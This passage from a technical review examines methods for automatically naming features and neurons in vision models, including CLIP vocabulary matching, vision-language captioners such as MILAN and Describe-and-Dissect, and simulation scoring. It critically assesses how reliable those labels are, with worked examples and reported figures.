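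The labels did less well in a comparison with annotated photographs. Rao and colleagues used the 102 attributes of the SUN Attributes data set as the vocabulary and compared the names of each image's active features with its annotated attributes. The average IoU was 18.3%. Matching the images directly to the attribute names with CLIP gave 22.0%, so much of the disagreement with the annotators occurs even without naming SAE features.

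The names were good enough for sorting features into broad groups. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to separate land birds from water birds, using pictures in which every land bird had land behind it and every water bird had water. The classifier used five features per class, which the researchers sorted by name alone into birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull", "ducks") and everything else ("forest", "clic", "landing", "beach", "canoeing"). Removing the second group raised accuracy on land birds over water from 71.3% to 86.6%, and on water birds over land from 57.5% to 71.3%. This kind of sorting tolerates many naming errors, since "sparrow" could be the wrong species and still be in the right group, and the researchers could sort "clic" without knowing what it meant.

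### When the right word is missing

Like the procedure that labelled feature 5581, both routes return a word even when none fits. Rao and colleagues show this with two features that were both named "bridge". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature received the more specific name. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge. Two features named "tree" were renamed "ornaments" and "branches" in the same way. The first responded to Christmas trees.

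"Prague" is a worse label than "bridge", but this is hard to notice because the name sounds specific, and anyone who checks it against a few of the images that activate the feature most strongly may well find a picture of Prague.

An invented example shows how unstable such names can be. Suppose a feature responds to weathervanes and the vocabulary does not contain "weathervane". The labeller averages the similarity between each word and the 20 top-activating images, with these results:

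| Word | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| rooster | 0.243 |
| steeple | 0.241 |
| roof | 0.228 |
| weathervane (not in the vocabulary) | 0.310 |

The label is "rooster", since many weathervanes have that shape. Its similarities to the 20 images total 4.86, against 4.82 for "steeple", a lead of 0.002 per image. Suppose the probing set had lacked one of these images, a rooster-shaped vane with a similarity of 0.28 to "rooster" and 0.22 to "steeple". The next image in line, an arrow-shaped vane on a church with similarities of 0.22 and 0.28, would take its place. The total for "rooster" would fall to 4.80, and the total for "steeple" would rise to 4.88. The label would then be "steeple", even though the feature is the same, and both labels are wrong. Averaging the image vectors before comparing them with the words, as Dreyer and colleagues do, would give the same ranking if all the vectors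 have length 1.

A longer list of candidate labels helps but still misses some concepts. Dreyer and colleagues used the class names of ImageNet-21k and found strongly active features for "clipart", "game rendering" and "US states", which are not among those names. Phrases are even harder to cover because there are so many. Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs of words, but 20,000 words make about 200 million pairs, so for each neuron they combined only its 100 best single words. They call the first results promising but say the method still needs to use less computation and become more consistent.

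Even a pair of words does not show how two things are related. "Dog" and "frisbee" fit a dog catching a frisbee as well as a dog asleep next to one. Using a list of full sentences might not solve the problem, because CLIP is reputed to be poor at relations, counting, and matching adjectives to objects. Labels can sometimes capture a count, though. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports a feature for groups of three that was named "trio", which was possible because English has a single word for such a group.

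### The gap between images and texts

CLIP's training makes the vectors of an image and its caption more similar than those of mismatched pairs, but not equal. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation they called the modality gap. They argued that untrained networks produce vectors that all point in similar directions, so the two encoders start with vectors in two different narrow cones, and that training then preserves a distance between the cones. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) disputes the emphasis on the starting point, since a gap remained in a simulation that removed this and other proposed causes. It attributes the gap to the contrastive training itself. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as a common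 property of models like CLIP.

This sounds fatal for a method that looks for the nearest word, but a uniform gap would not change any label. Suppose that every text vector t is the sum of an offset g, which all texts share, and a part t′ that depends on the word. For any image vector or feature direction x,

x · t = x · g + x · t′

The term x · g is the same for every word, so it shifts all of a feature's scores equally and doesn't change which word scores highest.

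However, x · g differs between features, and that affects any attempt to say how good a label is. A similarity of 0.25 may be a good match for one feature and a poor one for another. The empty text that Dreyer and colleagues use is a partial correction. For feature k with average image vector x̄, the score of a label is

s(t) = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, empty text)

The second term does not depend on t either, so it cannot correct a wrong label. It sets the zero point of the score, so a negative score means that an empty text matches the images better than the best label does.

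Another remedy is to subtract the average image vector from all images and the average text vector from all texts, as Zaigrajew and colleagues do before training their SAEs. Even then, the similarity values depend on details of the calculation. Their SAE has its own offset (b_dec in the notation used earlier), which they tried subtracting from the word vectors before comparing these with the feature directions. Good matches scored about 0.5 without this subtraction and only about 0.2 with it. More than 95% of the words had the same best-matching feature either way, so rankings can stay largely the same even when the similarity values are not comparable.

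It is also unclear whether the modality gap should be closed completely. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that two earlier papers that tried to narrow it after training reported that doing so may make the model worse at other tasks.

In practice, the gap between images and text may not be uniform. If some words lie closer than others to images in general, they will score well for many features, whatever those features respond to. The second term of SoftWPMI corrects for this, so a word that fits one neuron no better than it fits the average neuron in the layer scores zero, however high its raw similarities are. The term also penalizes overly broad labels such as "animal", which fits the images of many neurons in a layer full of animal detectors. But it cannot distinguish a word that is close to all images from one that is correct for many neurons.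 If a third of the neurons in a layer responded to dogs, "dog" would lose points for all of them. The direction-based method, as Rao and colleagues use it, has no such correction. The label "clic" in their bird classifier may be a word that lies close to images in general, or it may just have been the nearest available word for something missing from the vocabulary.

### Ambiguous words, compound nouns and written text

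CLIP can also match the wrong image to a word that is on the list. Dreyer and colleagues searched for such cases using SAE features of a CLIP model and ImageNet class names.

For each class, they first estimated how much each feature normally contributes to the similarity between the class name and the class's own images. They recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this contribution. They then looked at images from other classes that matched the name about as well as the real ones did, meaning that the similarity was no more than 1.5 standard deviations below the class average. For each feature on such an image, they calculated

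z = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the feature's contribution on that image. A value above 3 means that the feature contributes far more than it does for real members of the class. The researchers inspected the flagged features by hand and collected more than 220 failures, of four kinds:

- Ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.
- Compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", which can attract images that fit only part of the name.
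- Written text in the image.
- Spurious correlations, where something that often accompanies the class is enough for a match.

They then measured how well CLIP separated real images of a class from these distractors, using the AUROC with the real images as positives. They also trained linear classifiers on the same image vectors, without any text. CLIP's text matching handled spurious correlations better than the classifiers did, but it did significantly worse with ambiguous names and written text. Since both methods used the same image vectors, the vectors contained the information needed to distinguish a crane the bird from a crane the machine, and the ambiguous word caused the confusion.

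The experiment tested classification, but a labeller performs the same operation in the other direction. A feature for construction machines and a feature for wading birds could both receive the label "crane", which would be correct for both but wouldn't distinguish them. A feature for Egyptian statues could be labelled "Egyptian cat". In the experiment, longer descriptions improved the results overall. Templates such as "an image of..." did too, though they were less effective against ambiguity than against written text. Larger CLIP models also did better. To use longer descriptions in labelling, someone has to write out each sense of each ambiguous word beforehand.

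Written text complicates labelling because the model under study, like CLIP, may respond to it. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes "dog" and "cat" features whose strongest images include photographs, abstract logos and pictures of written words. "Dog" is a reasonable label for the dog feature, but a reader would probably not expect it to cover a picture with no animal in it. A labeller that can read may also make the opposite error, choosing "sale" for a feature that responds to any overlaid text because several of its top images happen to contain that word. Sometimes the right label can be found, as when CLIP-Dissect found that a neuron in an early layer of an ImageNet classifier responded to text.

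Many of these studies use a CLIP model to label the features of another CLIP model, or even its own features. Dreyer and colleagues warn that their labeller, a small CLIP model, may suffer from spurious correlations and ambiguous language. Errors that the two models share are the hardest to find. For example, if the model under study confuses airport terminals with planes, a feature may be active on both. If the labeller confuses them too, "plane" will have a high similarity to all of the feature's images, and the label will wrongly look like a good match. Scoring the finished label with CLIP similarity would repeat the error, but human annotations do not have this problem.

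### Leaving features without a name

A labeller can avoid many bad names by giving none. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this with the direction route and a vocabulary of the most frequent single words in web image captions. A name had to meet three conditions:

1. Its cosine similarity to the feature's direction is above 0.42.
2. This similarity is more than twice that of the second-best word.
3. It is the only name for that feature, namely the word with the highest similarity.

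They applied these rules to several kinds of SAE. A ReLU SAE uses the penalty λ described earlier, and a top-k SAE keeps the k largest activations. Their own design, the Matryoshka SAE, applies several values of k at once during training and sums the reconstruction errors. This encourages the strongest few features to capture the coarse content of an image and the rest to add detail. The version shown here gives more weight to smaller values of k. The table shows how many names met all three conditions.

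| SAE | 6,144 features | 12,288 features | 24,576 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 97 | 31 | 16 |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| Matryoshka | 140 | 132 | 121 |

The best result in the table is 238 names for 6,144 features, or 3.9%. The share is 2.3% for the Matryoshka SAE and drops to 0.5% in the largest version. Quadrupling the number of features did not produce more names in any row.

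The other 96% or more of the features may still be meaningful. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a feature that responds perfectly to blue would fail the second condition, because its second-best word would be almost as close as the best. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary prevents firm conclusions. A near-tie can mean that the right word is missing, as with the weathervanes, or that the vocabulary contains several words for the same thing. Merging synonyms before applying the rule would help with the second case.

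The surviving names include "smile" (similarity 0.59), "germany" and "ireland". The strongest images and captions for "smile" show or mention smiles. To test "germany", the researchers started from a photograph of an Irish police vehicle and strengthened that feature. The second-nearest image in the data set was then a German police vehicle. As with the bird classifier, this test shows the feature's effect on the rebuilt vector, not which pictures activate it.

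A milder threshold keeps more labels but raises their average quality less. Oikarinen and Weng chose a cut-off for SoftWPMI that kept 70% of the neurons in one network and 78% in another. The average human rating was 0.75 above the cut-off and 0.53 below it, so the score does help predict label quality. However, they chose the cut-off to reach 0.75 on those same ratings, so it might do slightly worse on new neurons.

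Features without a good name can still be useful. Dreyer and colleagues searched the strongly active ones, those with an average activation above 3.0 on their top 20 images. They found features for image captions, car logos and the letter O or digit 0, as well as the watermark feature. This approach requires someone to look at each feature, and the activation threshold excludes most of the features that are hard to describe. Of the 30,000 features in one SAE, 17,455 were active on at least 20 images, and most of those had top images that did not look much alike. Activation strength and visual similarity among the top images had a correlation of 0.75, so the weakly active features tended to be the hardest to describe.

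A wrong label can pass a similarity threshold if it matches the images well, such as "product photo" for a feature that detects watermarks. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron in an early layer "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes. A threshold may not catch this error, because pictures of zebras are similar to the word "zebra".

*Sparse CLIP* trains CLIP so that its image and text vectors are sparse and use the same features, instead of adding an SAE to a finished CLIP. Words can then activate a feature just as images can, and the words that activate it most provide its name. This removes the need to compare a direction with a text vector, but the method cannot label the features of existing models. The paper reports a close match between words and images for most features, with some exceptions among places. One feature, which the paper calls "British", has top images of British currency,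 buildings and food, while the words that activate it most are mainly the names of cities. A program that used the top word as the label would probably have named the feature after a city.

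## Labels written by vision-language models from example images

A label chosen from a list cannot be more precise than the words on the list. People who looked at the images that activate neurons have written descriptions such as "the legs of animals" and "two of the same object next to each other", which a vocabulary of single words does not contain. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, can produce such phrases, and many newer methods use them to write labels.

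### From top images to a short phrase

The software picks the images that activate the feature most strongly, usually between 5 and 25 of them. It often marks where in each image the activation is high, by cropping the image, masking the rest or overlaying a heatmap. It then sends the images to the vision-language model with a prompt to describe what they have in common. Either a length limit in the prompt keeps the answer to a phrase or a sentence, or a second model shortens it.

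*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a typical method. It labels features of a vision-language model, so each example is an image with a text. The labeller receives the five examples that activate a feature most strongly and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". It is instructed to rely on consistent patterns, be specific and not hedge. The labeller then sorts other active examples and random ones by whether they match the description, and this sorting is scored with F1. Adding heatmaps to the images typically raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results, which is a large gain for a change in how the images look. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same gain, but it describes the procedure in almost the same words, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

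### MILAN: a captioner trained on human descriptions

Earlier captioning data sets described single photographs as a whole, not what marked regions of several photographs have in common. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) therefore collected their own data for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven networks and had three people describe each one from the 15 images that activated it most strongly, with the most active regions highlighted. They told the annotators that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things.

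They trained a captioner on these descriptions and called the method MILAN. For a new neuron, the captioner proposes 50 descriptions, and MILAN keeps the one with the highest score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of 15 highlighted images, and p(d | E) is the probability that the captioner assigns to description d. p(d) comes from a language model trained on the same descriptions but given no images. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the images. Hernandez and colleagues used λ = 0.2 because larger values tend to produce ungrammatical text.

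Suppose, as an invented example, that the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "the legs of animals" 0.06, while the language model gives them 0.05 and 0.0005. The captioner alone would choose "animals". With the correction, the scores are −1.70 and −1.29, so MILAN chooses "the legs of animals". But the language model's probability, p(d), only measures how common a phrase is among descriptions of neurons. MILAN does not check whether the neuron ignores animals whose legs are out of view, so the correction makes the label more specific whether or not the neuron itself is that specific.

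To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data and compared MILAN's labels for that network's neurons with the human descriptions. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing vectors for their words. On four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, *Network Dissection* between 0.21 and 0.25, and the captioner without the correction between 0.27 and 0.34.

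The human descriptions had an average BERTScore between 0.17 and 0.27 when compared with one another, depending on the network. Oddly, they matched MILAN's labels more closely than they matched one another. Differences in how the scores were averaged might explain part of this. MILAN's plainer wording may also contribute, because plain wording may resemble many different descriptions a little. Its labels averaged 2.7 words, against 4.5 for the human descriptions.

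A later check supports that suspicion. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, took 103 neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. They used two text encoders to compare the output of several labellers with those descriptions. They also tried giving every neuron the same label, "depictions".

| Label | Similarity to human descriptions, CLIP | Similarity, MPNet |
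| --- | --- | --- |
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 |

The constant label scored best on both measures. Bai and colleagues concluded that the data set is too noisy for comparing labelling methods, and I see no way to avoid that conclusion for scores of this kind.

Cleaner descriptions would solve only part of the problem. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) argue in *CoSy* that people who are shown a neuron's most activating images describe only those images, which may not represent the neuron's overall behaviour.

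Hernandez and colleagues presented their comparison as a sanity check and argued that the real test is whether labels help people do something. In one such test, they trained a classifier on a set of images, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on images with random class names. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined. Removing 13 of these neurons raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%. The gain was 3.1 percentage points if the researchers did not use the misleading images to decide when to stop removing neurons. For this test, the labels only had to be right about whether writing was involved. MILAN made some strange mistakes on finer distinctions, such as labeling a neuron "noodle dishes" when its images included brass instruments.

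### Describe-and-Dissect: caption, summarise, select

By 2024, general-purpose models could replace the specially trained captioner. Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, first crops the most active regions from a neuron's top-activating images and adds the crops to the probing set. It also keeps the whole images, because crops can lose the subject. For one neuron, the crops showed only blue, while the whole images showed water.

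The captioning model BLIP then describes each top image separately, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turns the captions into five candidate labels of one to five words. To choose among them, the method uses an image generator to make ten pictures of each candidate and runs all 50 through the network under study. A candidate scores well if its pictures activate the neuron strongly and resemble the original top images according to CLIP.

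Unlike the captioning and summary steps, the selection step lets the neuron's response to new images influence the label. On 200 neurons, it raised the average human rating only slightly, from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, with no change in the earliest of the four layers. Requiring the new images to resemble the top images may limit the benefit, because it favours whatever the top images happen to share.

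The main test used 1,000 neurons from two networks, with three raters per neuron. The raters saw four labels and the ten images that activated the neuron most strongly, and judged whether each label accurately described most of the images. The table shows the results for the larger group, 800 neurons from a ResNet-50.

| Method | Average rating (1 to 5) | Chosen as best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% |
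| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% |
| *Network Dissection* | 3.14 | 12.7% |

Bai and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the responses because the rater chose as best a label to which they had not given their highest score. They also acknowledge that ranking images by average activation may have disadvantaged MILAN, for which it would be better to rank them by the highest activation anywhere in the image. More importantly, the raters saw only the most strongly activating images, as in the CLIP-Dissect study, so a label that is far too broad could receive the highest score.

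Labels for the ResNet-50's output neurons can be checked against the names of the classes those neurons represent. Across all 1,000 output neurons, the average MPNet similarity between label and class name was 0.46 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.28 for MILAN. Describe-and-Dissect's labels were clearly better, although a similarity of 0.46 is hard to translate into a share of correct labels.

These figures are dated, since both BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo are obsolete. The paper's evidence on newer models is mixed. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo raised the similarity from 0.14 to 0.45, but only on 26 output neurons where GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored far below its average for the whole layer. A newer captioner, BLIP-2, sometimes missed simple patterns in early layers that BLIP had caught, so a model that describes photographs better may not be better at identifying a texture they share.

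A labeller would return a label even if a neuron's example images were arbitrary, and one result may be an example of this. Bai and colleagues labelled a classifier of satellite images, using a probing set that combined satellite images with ImageNet and Broden. Labels mentioning "fishing" covered 41.65% of the neurons in one layer. Removing all of these neurons left the accuracy unchanged for all ten classes, and the researchers concluded that the neurons were irrelevant to the task. Another possibility is that many of them were never active. All images tie for such a neuron, so its "top images" are whichever ones the software lists first. These could be from ImageNet's first class, the tench, a fish that anglers often pose with in photos. I can't confirm this from the published figures.

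### Agents and larger labellers

MAIA (2024) gives a vision-language model tools as well as images. According to Dreyer and colleagues' SemanticLens paper, a user asks what a neuron encodes, and the model chooses which tools to call. It can collect images that strongly activate the neuron, crop them, form a hypothesis and test it, and it repeats this several times before answering.

If a neuron seems to respond to hummingbirds, an agent could crop the feeder out of an image and see whether the activation drops, while a labeller with a fixed set of images has to guess whether the feeder matters. But the agent chooses its own experiments, and it isn't required to look for images that would refute its first idea. The method also appears to be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which compares labelling methods, evaluates most of them on all 2,048 neurons of one layer and all 3,072 of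 another, but evaluates MAIA on a random 100 from each.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, applied the simpler approach to SAE features. They trained an SAE on one layer of the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-8B and had the larger LLaVA-OV-72B write free-text labels from the image regions where each feature was active. As evidence, they emphasise that setting features to high values steers the smaller model's behaviour. This concerns the features' effects on output and does not test whether the labels fit the activating images. The two models also belong to the same family, so they may share some mistakes, as two CLIP models can.

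### Two studies from 2026

Recent papers often produce labels as a by-product of other work, using much stronger models than earlier papers but not testing the labels much more. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) built a detector for images that differ from a classifier's training data. It compares an image's SAE activations with the average for the predicted class. They used labels written by GPT-5.5 to explain what the detector found, but the detector itself does not use the labels, so its good results don't show whether the labels are faithful.

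The paper says it uses 25 images per feature, but the prompt and the published examples use a grid of nine. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of images that can activate a feature. One of the SAE settings keeps 128 of 2,048 features active for each input, so the average feature is active on about 6% of images, or about 80,000 of the roughly 1.28 million in an ImageNet training set.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested the labels for "concept agreement" with images, but did not score them against the features' activations. They took 200 ordinary images and 200 from outside the training distribution, found the most active features in each layer, and asked GPT-5.5 whether each feature's label suited the image. They told it to reject a label only if it clearly did not describe the image or mentioned things that were not there. Agreement was higher for ordinary images, especially in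 later layers.

This comparison is lenient, and the same model wrote and judged the labels. It also covers only images that strongly activate the feature, so it cannot reveal a label that is too broad. The researchers interpret the lower agreement on unusual images as a sign that those images activate unsuitable concepts. But the experiment cannot rule out that the labels are at fault, because the model wrote them from ordinary images only. For example, a feature labelled "spiders on a spider web" might respond to any thin radiating lines, in which case an X-ray or a sketch might activate it appropriately.

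Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested their labels in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They trained sparse autoencoders on two encoders, the general-purpose DINOv3 and the medical BiomedParse, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. For each of 100 features per encoder, they took the 20 images that activated the feature most strongly and chose the five least similar to one another, which should make the images less likely to share a theme by coincidence. MedGemma 27B, a medical vision-language model, then wrote a description of the feature from these five images and their metadata, including anatomy, type of scan and patient demographics.

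A separate run of MedGemma 27B then received the same images with five descriptions, the feature's own and four from other features, and ranked the descriptions by how well they fit the images. Random ranking would give the feature's own description an average rank of 3.

| Encoder | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third or lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 1.26 | 83 of 100 | 11 | 6 |
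| BiomedParse | 1.48 | 70 of 100 | 17 | 13 |

The results are far better than chance, but the 100 features were the most monosemantic in each SAE, out of a list of 8,192. Wesp and colleagues measured this with

M = C × S, where S = 1 − H / log 121

C is the average overlap (IoU) between the sets of organs visible in each pair of the feature's ten strongest images. H is the entropy of the organ counts, which is low when a few organs dominate, and 121 is the number of organs in the annotations. M is 1 if all ten images show only the liver, and 0.86 if they all show the liver and the spleen.

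The researchers selected features whose strongest images showed the same organs, then asked a model what those images had in common and supplied the anatomy as text. These are close to ideal conditions for a labeller. The figures of 83% and 70% apply to about 1% of each SAE's list and can't be extended to the rest, where the top images are more mixed. The selection may also contribute to the difference between the encoders, because DINOv3's best features already had much higher values of M.

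A label can also rank first in this task even if it is much too broad. If a feature responds to the left kidney in CT scans, the judge will rank "abdominal CT" above four descriptions of heads, knees and chests. And since the judge sees the same images from which the label was written, the task cannot show whether the label fails on others. Wesp and colleagues describe their evidence as indirect and call expert evaluation a key next step.

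### Why a shared description is weak evidence

Almost any few photographs have something in common, but these prompts are written as if whatever the images share is what the feature responds to. Karmacharya and colleagues tell GPT-5.5 that each feature looks for "some particular thing" and ask for the main thing it finds. Their three worked examples, which include "white and brown dogs", all have a clear answer. The prompt doesn't show the model what to write when the nine images are unrelated.

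Bai and colleagues go further by asking for a label that covers most of the similarities, "not necessarily all". In one of their prompt's worked examples, four captions describe textured backgrounds and a fifth describes a white windmill with a red door, and the correct answer is given as "multicolored textiles". This teaches the labeller to ignore the windmill, which is sensible if it is a stray image, but the label will miss part of what the neuron responds to if the neuron also responds to windmills.

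The word "most" makes a large difference to which labels are possible. In the earlier example of a watermark feature, 70 of the 100 active images were product photos. If the nine strongest images are like a random draw from these 100, the chance that all nine are product photos is 0.7⁹, or 4%, so a labeller that has to cover every image can rarely answer "product photo". The chance that at least five are product photos is 90%, so a labeller that only has to cover most of the images usually can.

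Showing the vision-language model images on which the feature is inactive would help more than rewording the prompt. A few product photos without watermarks, on which the feature is zero, would rule out the wrong label. Random inactive images would rarely do this, because few are product photos. The useful ones resemble the top images but don't activate the feature. Bai and colleagues mention a 2023 method, FALCON, that searches for such images, though it then chooses words with CLIP instead of writing free text.

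Better models do not remove the problem and can make it harder to see. Describe-and-Dissect fell back on the label "patterned items" for a neuron with no clear single theme. MILAN produced "similar color patterns" for a neuron whose images a person had described as "sea life", a concept missing from MILAN's training data. Readers can at least see that labels this vague may be unreliable, but a stronger model told not to hedge is more likely to find a precise phrase that fits the images.

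One neuron in the MILAN study responded to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's label left out the cupcakes. A current vision-language model might write "round, pale shapes with small dark spots", which covers both. The neuron may detect that pattern, or it may respond to dog faces and cupcakes as two unrelated things. Its top images fit both explanations, but testing it on other objects with the pattern, such as buttons or chocolate-chip biscuits, would help distinguish them.

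## Scoring a label by predicting activations from it

Simulation scoring tests a label on inputs that the labeller was not given. A model called the simulator receives the label and these inputs, but not the feature's activations, and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each input. The simulation score measures how well these predictions agree with the real activations.

### Origin in language models

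Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has one activation per token. GPT-4 read the texts on which a neuron was most active, together with the activations, and wrote a short label. It then used the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of the scoring texts. The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

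The choice of texts caused trouble from the start. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on this work, explain that most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text contains little activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. They had a more demanding test as well, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs:

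ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the model's output after this replacement, and D(mean) is the change when the neuron's mean activation is used instead. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged. This test takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.

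OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of labels scored poorly, but that over 1,000 neurons had a label scoring at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, gave the number as about 1,700 and tested a random 300 of them.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. Huang and colleagues also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label. Precision was 0.64, so neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the cases their labels covered. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Recall was 0.50, so half of what activated the neurons did not fit their labels. F1 averaged 0.56 for the labels, compared with 0.00 for labels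 paired with random neurons.

Among these 300 labels, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1. All 300 had simulation scores of 0.8 or more, which left little variation to correlate with F1. Labels scoring 0.8 may still be better than labels scoring 0.1, but the result does show that a high simulation score doesn't guarantee a high F1.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can score well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. If "2001" appears in one text in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%. Otherwise the label gets a perfect score, although its precision on a balanced set of the two years is only 0.5.

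EleutherAI, a research group that works on language models, describes simulation scoring as "biased toward recall" for this reason. But this recall is limited, because half of the texts come from the very top of the neuron's range. A label can fit the strongest activations and still miss most of the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero and found that recall was even lower than precision.

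### From tokens to image patches

A language model can read a token but not an image patch. Chiaburu and colleagues get around this by putting the patches into words. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They train an SAE on patch vectors, so that each feature has an activation at each place in an image.
2. They divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 cells. LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describes the texture, shapes and colours in each cell.
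3. They average the feature's activations within each cell, convert the averages to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and find the ten images with the highest average activation. Gemma, a language model, reads the captions and activations for five of these images and writes a one-sentence label.
4. Gemma receives the label and the captions for the other five top images and five random ones. It predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each of the 160 cells.
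5. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real numbers.

One of their published examples comes from a collection of bird photographs. Gemma labeled the feature as green vegetation, specifically the textures, veins and shapes of leaves, grass and plants, and the label scored 0.76. For a cell showing grass, Gemma predicted 9 and the real value was 5, but correlation ignores differences in scale. The captions Gemma used to write the label also described a cell of blue and white sky with an activation of 6, as high as for a curled leaf and higher than the 5 for a grassy field. Two cells showing feathers had a value of 3. The feature may respond to whatever surrounds the bird, in which case the label is too narrow despite its good score.

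Chiaburu and colleagues tested three types of SAE on three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer) and three image collections (birds, 100 ImageNet classes and the 101 object categories of Caltech 101), for a total of 27 configurations. Two of the SAE types, ReLU and top-k, appeared earlier. The third, matching pursuit, picks one feature at a time, choosing the one whose direction best fits what is still missing from the rebuilt vector. In these tests it made 100 picks per patch. The last column shows the average of the published means for each SAE type.

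| SAE | Features active per patch | Lowest mean score | Highest mean score | Average of nine configurations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 50% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Top-k | 20% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

An SAE with half of its features active on every patch is hardly sparse, so the first row is weak evidence about SAEs as people normally use them. The selection of features also limits the results. Each SAE had 12,288 features, and Chiaburu and colleagues scored at most 200 per configuration, choosing those with the highest average activation over all images. This favours features that are active in many images. Rarer features, which make up most of a typical SAE, could score higher or lower.

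As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions among the patches for 100 features of one configuration, the ReLU SAE on DINOv2 and birds. The mean score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma cannot score well by guessing that most values are low or that the middle of a picture is more active than its corners. The control does not show how much of the 0.35 depends on having the right label. In bird photographs, almost any label that mentions feathers will separate the bird from its background, so a label from another feature might also score well above zero. Shuffling the labels among the features while keeping the captions in place would measure how much the right label matters.

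Chiaburu and colleagues compared the mean simulation scores with six measures that take less computation than captioning and simulating, including reconstruction accuracy, the share of active features, the similarity between feature directions, and the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how alike a feature's activating images are. None correlated strongly (at least 0.6 in either direction) with the simulation score. The configuration with the highest simulation score had the second-lowest Monosemanticity Score of all 27. These comparisons use one average per configuration, so they don't show whether the measures agree about single features. But they give no reason to expect that an SAE with accurate reconstruction will have features that are easy to label.

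### A user study with two features

Chiaburu and colleagues also asked whether people find the same predictions easy or hard. Each participant saw five images for a feature, with each cell's activation marked on them as low, medium or high, and described what the feature responded to. The participant then predicted the level of every cell in ten more images. The study used only two features, one for tree branches and one for water, because two took 25 minutes on average. The researchers kept the 16 of 21 participants whose descriptions were specific enough to use.

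Six of the 20 test images contained no activation, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation for them. For each of the other 14, they measured separately how well Gemma's predictions and the participants' predictions matched the real values. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

An interval that wide covers anything from a weak correlation to a very strong one. Even the middle value is hard to interpret, because both Gemma and the participants did better on water (0.88 and 0.63) than on branches (0.66 and 0.51). Mixing images from an easier and a harder feature produces a positive correlation even if the two sets of scores are unrelated within each feature.

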